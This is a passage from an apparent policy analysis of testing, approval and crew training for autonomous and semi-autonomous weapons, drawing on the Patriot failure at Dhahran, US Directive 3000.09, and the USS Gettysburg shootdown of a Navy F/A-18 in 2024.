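Most of the people in both studies were students, and none were deciding whether to fire a missile. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But the West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians did. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show what difference experience makes, so a navy would have to test its own crews.

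It should also avoid reducing the results to an average, which can hide a rare but serious failure, such as a ship shooting down an airliner. If the nurses' tool were at its best in nine cases out of ten and at its worst in the other, their average performance would still improve by about 43 percent (taking the middle of each range).

For the warship, testers could have several crews identify the same 60 tracks, some with correct labels, some with doubtful labels, some with wrong labels marked as high-confidence, and some with no labels. The researchers concede that such tests are slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, but the tests would still cost much less than 3,000 live trials.

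### What trials miss

Software may meet conditions that were missing from its training data. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on data from the Middle East. It was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion, so its developers needed satellite images of Ukraine to retrain it.

The group also argues that neither operators nor software can reliably recognise such failures as they happen. This is a little too pessimistic, because engineers can program software to compare new inputs with its training data and warn when they differ. The 2024 manual tells testers to make timely detection of this "data drift" possible. But the software will give no warning if engineers have overlooked a difference that matters.

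An enemy can also create the conditions in which the software fails. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed limit sign. Software with this kind of weakness could pass 3,000 random trials and then fail every time an enemy used the trick. More random trials would not help much, but a team paid to fool the software might find the weakness before an enemy does. The manual requires this kind of testing, including attempts to corrupt the training data. If the team fails, the software may still be vulnerable to an enemy with more time.

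Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep a person involved partly because people can recognise attempts to trick the machine. A driver can see the tape on a stop sign, but an operator who sees only a false radar track has no similar sign of tampering.

Rare civilian behaviour is a problem for testing even without an enemy. Suppose that one flight in 5,000 is a medical flight that takes off at short notice and stays low, and that the software would attack every such flight but no others. Its false engagement rate of 1 in 5,000 would easily meet the requirement, and 3,000 random trials would have a 55 percent chance of including no medical flights. Testers therefore have to ask pilots and air traffic controllers what unusual flights occur, add the dangers identified in the hazard analysis, and stage those cases.

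### A hundred hours at Dhahran

Short trials can also miss faults that develop slowly, such as the one in the Patriot battery that failed to stop a Scud at Dhahran in 1991. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains the fault.

The Army had planned to use Patriot in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move each battery after a few hours. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in one place for long periods and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles per hour.

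Patriot's computer kept time by counting tenths of a second from when it was switched on. To predict where a target would appear next, it converted that count into a number with a fractional part, but storing the result in only 24 bits lost some precision. The error grew the longer the computer ran. The radar searched for the target only within a "range gate", a limited area around the predicted position, and the timing error moved that area away from the target.

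| Hours of continuous use | Timing error | Shift in the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| **20** | **0.0687 s** | **137 m** |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After a battery had been running for about 20 hours, a Scud would be outside the range gate. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and it never engaged the missile.

The shift also depended on the target's speed. For an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour, it would have been only about 7 metres after three hours. The Army could have run 3,000 three-hour trials without a failure, 9,000 hours in all, and still not have learned what would happen after 100 hours of continuous use.

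Israeli crews recorded data from their own batteries, and on 11 February this data showed the Patriot project office that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Project officials said Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grew steadily, so it would reach that level after 20 hours, but the Army did not calculate this.

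On 21 February 1991, the Army's Patriot project office warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have cleared the timing error in 60 to 90 seconds. The Army had released corrected software on 16 February, but because wartime transport was slow, it didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the Scud hit.

The Army later ran an endurance test. For any new weapon, testers should report the longest time they have run it continuously, and crews should treat that time as a limit until someone tests a longer one.

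### What simulation can add

The 2024 manual recommends combining live trials with two kinds of simulation, one in which real people operate simulated equipment and another in which the people are simulated too. Testers can use simulations to stage rare and dangerous events, plant errors safely, and run exactly the same raid with two different displays.

They can also run the software on a million harmless simulated tracks overnight. If it attacks none of them, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for the simulated world. If every simulated airliner flies along the centre of its airway, the software is never tested on one like Flight 655, which flew to one side. If the simulator resets the clock before each raid, the tests can never reveal a fault like the one at Dhahran.

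Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of a live trial. If it predicts that operators will take 15 seconds to identify an aircraft and they take 25, someone needs to correct the simulator before relying on its million tracks. Testers can also use the simulator to find the situations in which the software comes closest to a mistake, then try them at sea. These trials help find faults, but they don't belong in the 3/n calculation, because testers chose them for their difficulty.

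A simulator cannot reproduce operators' fear that they will die if they hesitate, so operators who wait for more evidence in a simulator may not wait in a real attack.

### After the software changes

When a weapon's software changes after its first operational test, the directive requires testers to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states, such as a new combination of modes and settings. New or revised states need tests of their own, and a change in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

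Patriot commanders created such a combination in 2003 when they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A short test with a false track in the computer would have shown what would happen when someone ordered the launchers back to ready. The commanders had not changed any code, but a new way of using a weapon can need testing as much as new software does.

Training a machine-learning model twice on the same data can produce two models that behave differently, so 3,000 clean trials of an old model don't show that its replacement is equally safe. The navy can replay the recordings of those 3,000 aircraft to the new model in an afternoon, which should reveal many new errors. But if developers keep correcting whatever fails, they will gradually fit the software to the recordings, so testers need to keep adding new recordings. They also have to repeat the planted-error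 tests with crews, because the new model may make mistakes that the crews have not learned to expect.

Thorough retesting conflicts with the directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the 1991 conflict, and it could not have run thousands of live trials each time. For an urgent update, a navy could require an operator's consent to each shot until testers finish their work. That restriction is harder to accept if the update is meant to stop missiles that move too fast for anyone to approve a shot.

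### Fewer people to check the tests

The main US testing rules predate 2025, but the Pentagon has since cut the office that independently checks whether programmes follow them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions there. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), the office was to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. The armed services still run the tests.

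GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but that still left nearly four programmes for each civilian post, compared with three before. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, or ones outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach units with undocumented shortcomings. Although these staff have a stake in the size of their office, they are also best placed to notice what it no longer checks.

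Weapons bought through a faster route get even less independent scrutiny. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Directive 3000.09 still requires tests for the autonomous weapons among the rest, but without the office's oversight, the service that wants a weapon has more freedom to judge whether the tests were good enough.

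Other offices that deal with military AI have changed too. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the responsible use of military AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. The directive makes the Pentagon's chief AI office responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. That office has been renamed, and Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that experts wanted it to publish the kind of information it used to.

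GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of the year. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon ended its public reports on weapons testing in August. This will make it harder for outsiders to judge the effect of the revisions.

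## Reviewing and approving the division

Test results matter only if someone with the power to reject the weapon sees them. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 gives this power to a few senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon twice unless it falls under one of four exemptions.

### Who signs, and what they must verify

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before it enters formal development. For the largest programmes, formal development starts at a purchasing decision called Milestone B, and for others after a review of the preliminary design. The weapon needs approval again before it is put into operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

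The Department of Defense requires the officials to verify different things at each review.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon finishes within the intended limits, stops or asks | No separate entry |
| Non-targets | The design and plan of use account for the risks | No separate entry |
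| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators | No separate entry | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI | Plans follow the department's ethical principles | Actual use will follow them |
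| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The first review mostly examines designs and plans, while the second examines evidence. The second review's list does not include limits of time and area or risks to non-targets, although the directive's general policy still requires the finished weapon to stay within the time and area limits. Reviewers should check both subjects again in the second review, because a weapon designed to avoid airliners may not avoid them in trials.

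If the military need is urgent, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, but a weapon that receives one still needs testing and a legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon had said little about which weapons had gone through the senior reviews.

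### The four exemptions

These weapons do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or massed attacks, and that target only equipment.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by targeting only equipment.
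4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

"Equipment" includes aircraft with people inside. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) lists aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets of supervised weapons. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive.

A Patriot battery defending a base would therefore probably qualify for the second exemption, even though Patriots shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The exemption is understandable because crews need such defences and may have only seconds to use them. But when a crew has little time to catch a mistake, the software needs more checking beforehand. Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary purchasing approvals, but the three senior officials do not have to review them.

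The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. Scharre explains that the original directive required a supervised weapon to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Such a weapon can now defend a base from elsewhere over a network, so the crew's ability to stop it may depend on a radio link. The third exemption is also looser than the second because it does not require the attack to be urgent or massed.

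### Three weapons under the rules

Suppose a navy mounts the gun with the three-position switch on a crewed warship. Using the second position against incoming missiles is exempt from the two senior approvals because an operator can stop the gun as it fires. A gun intended for use in the third position needs both approvals because nobody can stop it as it fires. The navy would also need them to use the second position against people, or to hunt boats that were not attacking.

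Suppose an operator marks a particular truck, and a drone then flies the last kilometre and strikes it by itself. The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, so it is exempt from senior review. Now suppose its maker has also installed software that can search for any truck of the same model, but has switched that software off. The exemption depends on how the army *intends* to use the drone, so the army could argue that no senior review is needed. But commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval, and anyone who modifies a semi-autonomous weapon to make it autonomous generally needs a review. It would be safer to decide whether a drone needs review by what it can do with everything switched on.

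The third weapon is a drone that an officer sends to a square of desert ten kilometres on a side. For two hours it may look for one model of enemy rocket launcher and strike any it finds. This drone needs both approvals, even with a video link and a stop button, because supervised weapons that use lethal force can be exempt only when used for defence. The reviewers would need to know how often the drone mistakes a farm vehicle for a launcher, and what it does at the edge of the square, at the end of the two hours and when the link fails.

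### When a change needs a new approval

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if a change takes it outside what the officials approved. The directive lists changes to the algorithms, missions, places of use, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. This rule was new in 2023, and Scharre calls it "particularly consequential".

The difference has to be substantial, but the directive does not define "substantial". Sending the searching drone to a coastal town instead of the desert clearly qualifies, and so does adding fuel trucks to its targets. It is unclear whether retraining its software on better pictures of the same launcher qualifies, because the new model might make fewer mistakes overall but attack a type of tractor that the old one ignored.

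Officials can make it easier to tell whether an approval covers a new version of a weapon by writing the approval in measurable terms. "Approved for use against rocket launchers" gives an engineer little to compare the new version with. If the approval also states the terrain, the longest flight and the highest acceptable false engagement rate, the engineer can check the new version against those limits.

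### What a legal review asks

The Pentagon's lawyers must review the acquisition or modification of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including the exempt ones. They check for consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Many other countries have a similar duty under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that protocol.

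Lawyers in such a review usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target. The searching drone is unlikely to fail the first two tests if it carries an ordinary warhead. The third depends on where the army plans to use it. Nearly everything shaped like a launcher in an empty desert may be one, but in a city a drone running the same software could strike delivery trucks.

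The lawyers who review a weapon need the testers' error rates and a description of where it is meant to be used. Their approval covers only the weapon and its expected use. A commander who sends a lawful drone to a crowded market can still break the law, so someone also has to judge each attack.

### Judgement, control and command

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", allows people to exercise that judgment before launch. Under the directive, reviewers must consider both how commanders will plan an attack and how they will carry it out. All three weapons could pass. On the ship, the captain sets the conditions under which the gun may fire. The operator of the first drone picks the truck, and the officer who launches the second picks the square, the time limit and the type of target.

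Many other governments prefer the standard of "meaningful human control". The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states supported it in a joint statement in September 2025. The term has no single agreed meaning, but Bode and Watts's conditions make it somewhat more specific by requiring that operators understand the weapon and the situation, and be able to question the weapon's choices and abort.

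The ship's gun might meet those conditions against the slower missile, which leaves the operator 57 seconds, but probably not against the faster one, because seven seconds is too short to question a doubtful track. Few navies would give up such a defence, so a treaty based on a strict reading of the conditions would need an exception for it. The drone sent to strike a chosen truck meets the conditions if the operator can see the truck clearly and call off the strike, but a version with no radio link after launch might not. The searching drone is the least likely to meet them, because nobody examines the particular target before it strikes. It could send a picture and wait for approval, but that would make it semi-autonomous.

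The term "meaningful human command" was proposed in 2026. Read literally, it would apply the test to the commander who sets the mission instead of the operator at the screen. This suits fast defences, in which the captain sets the conditions in advance. It is less reassuring for the searching drone, because the officer may have commanded the mission with great care and still know nothing about the vehicle that the drone hits.

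The first two standards can overlap. The Cove quotes a British policy that promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", which combines the stricter phrase with the flexible one. Reviewers would learn more from a record of who makes each judgement, what that person can see and how many seconds they have. An official could then refuse a weapon because its operator has four seconds to check a target. That reason is easier to defend than saying the level of judgement is not "appropriate".

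### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They did not agree on whether it would be binding. According to Jurist, a legal news site, they will decide that after the experts finish drafting.

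The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The experts now have to produce a text by a set date. But any state that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028, so the talks are unlikely to replace national reviews soon.

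### The June order and the new manager

American policy in 2026 has put more weight on speed. The president's June order called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The White House kept some requirements that favour careful review. Military AI must be reliable and controllable, which includes being able to monitor and correct it, and commanders remain accountable for its use. The order gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an updated version.

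A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned the defense secretary in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. Ordinary tests for accidents would not measure that risk, since the enemy would choose when to act and whom to harm.

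On 29 June the Pentagon created a manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) puts this person in charge of most smaller drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, defences against drones, and software for autonomy and swarms. Most of the largest existing programmes remain outside the manager's portfolio. The manager decides whether a programme moves to its next stage, sets its safety certification standards, oversees its operational tests and determines when it is ready for mass production. The manager can also stop a system from being fielded.

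One accountable person could fix a fault across many programmes, which might have helped when Patriot's testers found problems that nobody corrected. But this person also has to deliver drones quickly, under a memo stating that "speed of execution is paramount". A manager who is already late in delivering 10,000 drones will find it hard to set a stricter safety standard that delays them further.

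The memo does not change who signs under Directive 3000.09, but it brings most of the signatories closer to the programmes. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for research and acquisition sit on the manager's executive board. The deputy secretary, who can waive the reviews, chairs it. The fourth signatory, the under secretary for policy, is not a named member. That official still leads on policy but must coordinate policy on unmanned systems with the manager. The policy signature is therefore probably now the most independent of the four.

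The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authority from Congress, but according to a memo of 30 November, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

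### The defence bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would put the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. According to the Arms Control Association, human judgement under the draft requires that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would also ban autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

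The records and collected reports may be the most useful parts. They could show whether an error happened once or was common to every copy of the software, and they would give reviewers evidence from service as well as trials.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and would permit a command for robotic systems. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that this command would get "some test and evaluation authorities", so the organisation that wants the weapons might again help evaluate them. The committee would also rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

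The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover software that draws up target lists but does not fire weapons, which it may not cover now.

Both texts were committee drafts, and the two chambers had to agree on a single bill before any of the provisions could become law. In its memo of 30 November, the Pentagon still treated legislation for the new command as uncertain. The Senate draft would authorise such a command, so the final bill had probably not passed by then.

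### Certifying before the contract

The directive requires its first approval before formal development, but a drone that the army buys ready-made may need only the second, later approval. By then the army may have ordered thousands of them. An official who finds that operators cannot stop the drone after launch must either reject a weapon the army has already bought or accept the fault. Requiring certification before the contract award would let officials object while the army could still choose another supplier or negotiate a price that includes an abort function.

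The objection is that troops need these weapons now. According to the June memo on unmanned systems, adversaries together build millions a year, while the United States has been slow to field them. Hostile drones can kill soldiers during a six-month review, and those deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a faulty interceptor. In November the defense secretary issued guidance meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes these approvals as historically lengthy.

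That is a good reason to shorten approvals, but not to weaken the directive's senior review. A supervised gun that defends a base against drones is already exempt from that review, so the review cannot be what delays it. The Pentagon can waive the review for other urgent weapons. It discloses so little about its reviews that outsiders cannot tell how long they take.

Delay also matters more for some weapons than for others. A 60-day review, for example, would take up about 3 percent of a five-year missile programme, a short delay worth accepting to find a dangerous mode before anyone builds it. But if a drone's maker changes the software every 90 days, a full review of each version would take up two thirds of the time before the next one replaces it. For such a drone, the officials should approve a set of limits once and then allow any new version that tests show stays within those limits.

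Certifying a design before awarding a contract has its own weakness, because a company can promise almost anything on paper. The army could pay two or three companies for prototypes, have ordinary soldiers try to stop a mistaken attack with each, and award the main contract only to a company whose design passes. The certificate would cover features that are expensive to change later, such as the abort function, the limits on time and area, and what the operator sees. The army could leave error rates to the fielding review, when it has a finished weapon to test.

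## Training crews and keeping the system safe in service

A weapon can pass its reviews and still become unsafe in service, as equipment wears out, crews change and people skip steps the reviewers relied on. In one well-documented case, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024.

On paper, the ship's division of work was sound. Sensors and software gathered the evidence, several sailors judged what each track was, and the captain decided whether to fire. The admiral commanding the strike group (the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, its aircraft and its escorts) could overrule the captain.

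### Before the shootdown

The cruiser *Gettysburg* finished a long refit in 2023. During such refits the Navy cut each cruiser's crew from 350 sailors to 45, and WHRO (2025) reported that *Gettysburg* got its full crew back only 12 to 18 months before it deployed. In January 2024, according to GAO, inspectors found parts of the ship's weapons systems inoperable or degraded. The Navy fixed several of the problems, the crew intercepted a target with a missile in June, and the ship deployed in September.

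The crew of *Gettysburg* had little practice with the aircraft it would protect. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. The ship spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group, even though it was the air defence commander, which coordinates the group's defence against aircraft and missiles.

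The Gettysburg's equipment was also failing. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the ship share tracks and identities with others. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft exchange this information, kept dropping out. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* described intermittent faults in identification friend or foe (IFF), such as old replies staying on the screen.

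### The night of 21 December

The carrier launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen at about 5 p.m. *Gettysburg* had not taken part in the planning, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. According to Air Force Times, Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, so commanders sent some of the strike jets to defend the group. This surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to voice concern.

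Several of the ship's safeguards then failed together as the jets came back to land.

| What could have identified the jets | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | It malfunctioned, and the watch team did not know |
| Link 16 | It had been unreliable for weeks, and the jets' position reports did not identify them to the crew |
| The ship's main radar | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land |
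| An E-2D radar aircraft overhead | Its own radar had a fault |
| The crew's knowledge of the flights | A new watch was taking over, and people aboard believed all friendly aircraft had landed |

Two F/A-18s appeared on *Gettysburg*'s screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Early on 22 December local time (between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. on 21 December, Greenwich time), the ship fired a missile at each. Both crew members of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

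Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had labelled a cruise missile. But for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire. Other calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

Even a prompt order might not have saved the first jet. It could have prevented the shot at the second only if it had reached *Gettysburg* within about a minute, roughly the time between the two launches.

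### What a missing reply is worth

The watch team's ignorance of the IFF fault mattered because a missing reply means something different when the equipment is broken. Suppose 20 friendly jets and one enemy missile are approaching:

- If the IFF misses one friendly reply in 100, an average of 0.2 friendly jets appear silent, along with the missile. A silent track has an 83 percent chance of being the missile.
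- If it misses half of all friendly replies, ten friendly jets appear silent. The chance falls to 9 percent.

An operator who does not know the state of the equipment sees the same silent track in both cases.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* suggests that checks other than the IFF also failed for hidden reasons. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it from unnamed sources before the Navy released its investigation. He believed that three kinds of message were getting stuck in one Aegis program: IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the operators who recognise aircraft by their radar emissions. By his account, one such operator recognised the jet and pressed a button to report it, but the message did not get through.

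If Eyer is right, three checks that looked independent shared a single point of failure. The missile system also had a lock that kept it from firing at anything that had sent the correct encrypted IFF reply, but the lock was useless if the reply never arrived. A spoken report to the captain would have bypassed the faulty program, and Eyer thinks it might have averted the disaster.

### The finding against the captain

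The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that sailors on watch across the group had enough information and time to stop the mistake. The sailors had not given "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a superior until the superior responds. The investigators also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

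The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion. It does not mention the faulty equipment. But senior officers told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. They said the Navy had invested more than $55 million since the shootdown in fixing Aegis deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives.

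The finding is fair but incomplete. The IFF had been failing for weeks, so the captain could have learned that a missing IFF reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Washington Times (2025) also reports that "multiple data points" indicated the jets were friendly. The investigators knew about the broken equipment and held the captain responsible partly because he could have understood the faults and worked around them.

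However, they judged the decision against all the information available to the captain, which was more than he had in mind at the time. They accepted that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. Hawley, the Army psychologist, saw hindsight bias in the reprimand recommended after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, and the same bias may affect this judgment.

A captain also cannot repair software that the Navy has delivered to the whole fleet. Many other ships fought in the Red Sea with IFF faults without shooting down a friendly jet, so the fault alone was not enough to cause the shootdown. But those ships may have had more practice with their carriers, or fewer systems broken at once, so their record does not establish how much the software mattered or whether a different captain would have held fire.

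The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, gave a better explanation when he admitted that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. A short exercise, an unreliable IFF system or a helicopter landing might each have been tolerable alone, but nobody with the authority to restrict the ship considered their combined risk.

The captain left in January 2025 after a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has not published what discipline anyone received. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said discipline could include making sailors requalify for their watch. Requalifying makes sense for a sailor who did not know the procedure, but it would not help one whose screen did not show that the IFF was broken.

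### How the Army and Navy ran similar systems

Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things automatically, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that the Army and Navy used them very differently.

| | Patriot, around 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Batteries set it; Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | The ship's crew turns separate rules on and off |
| Decision to fire | The software, or an operator who confirmed its advice | Usually a person, with the captain responsible |
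| Identification | Largely the software | Several qualified sailors, even when the software could do it |
| Official attitude | Trust the system | Parts of the system may fail |

One person can have authority to set a weapon system's mode while another has authority to fire it, as happened in 2003 when a headquarters officer readied the Patriot launchers. The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire and still had not restored it when Hawley wrote in 2017. On *Gettysburg*, the captain was responsible for both the ship's settings and its shots. The admiral exercised what Eyer calls "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. This is quick, but it depends on the superior's staff noticing a mistake and speaking up within seconds.

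The two services also had different weaknesses in how they qualified crews. Patriot crews trained mainly to pass the certification that let them join their unit's rotation. The Army's board criticised this training for its "rote drills", and Hawley adds that routine transfers moved people on before they became proficient. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the software's labels and added incidents like the shootdowns to their training, but by 2017 it had not made the training much longer.

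The Navy certified both sailors and ships. The investigators wrote that the people on watch had been trained and certified to give forceful backup but did not give it. Eyer alleges that *Gettysburg* passed its pre-deployment training at a level that would once have counted as failure, because the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back. Whether or not he is right, certification was poor evidence of how the crew would perform with failing equipment and unfamiliar aircraft.

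The Navy's distrust of automation did not protect the jets either. *Gettysburg*'s sailors decided for themselves whether to fire, but they relied on IFF and Link 16 for much of what they believed about the aircraft around them. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't reply. If time is short, though, it says that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That advice is dangerous when the crew does not know how often the IFF is missing friendly replies.

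These cases are not enough to decide which service's approach is safer. Patriot units had to stop ballistic missiles, which leave people less time to respond, and nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each system tracked without incident.

### Why an untrained crew adds so little

Hawley claims that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. In the earlier example, software flagged 9.9 hostile tracks and 9.9 harmless ones. If an officer who has learned only the approval procedure approves 99 percent of both, the ship fires at 9.8 hostile tracks and 9.8 harmless ones. This is almost the same result as in automatic mode, but a few seconds later.

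An officer improves the result only by approving true alarms more often than false ones. That requires knowing when the software tends to be wrong, where to look for contrary evidence and how to stop the shot. Practising the steps for approving an engagement does not teach any of this. Hawley therefore disputes the common belief that more automation requires less expertise. Operators of an automated system have less to do from moment to moment but need to understand more, including how the software assigns labels.

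Crews also have to stay ready for something that hardly ever happens. A general who asked for help after the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley recommends that crews start by assuming the system can be wrong, and learn from experience which situations it handles well. Instructors should give them "tough cases" instead of repeating the same drill. A crew trained only on drills becomes brittle in the way the software is, and can handle little beyond what it has rehearsed. In tests of later Patriot software, Hawley still saw mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

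The claim is somewhat too strong. An untrained crew might hesitate or reject good advice, which software in automatic mode would not do. And on *Gettysburg* the people on watch reached the wrong conclusion themselves rather than simply approving a machine's decision. But the argument still applies to the information they used, because a crew that cannot tell when its IFF is broken has in effect relied on the IFF to determine who is friendly.

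Hawley also doubts how much training can achieve, because people are so poor at sustained monitoring. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for a nearly autonomous weapon. If he is right, a programme has to show, by testing with planted errors, that ordinary crews can do their job after the training they will actually get. It cannot use a training course to justify an allocation that gives the crew an impossible job.

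### What to check in service

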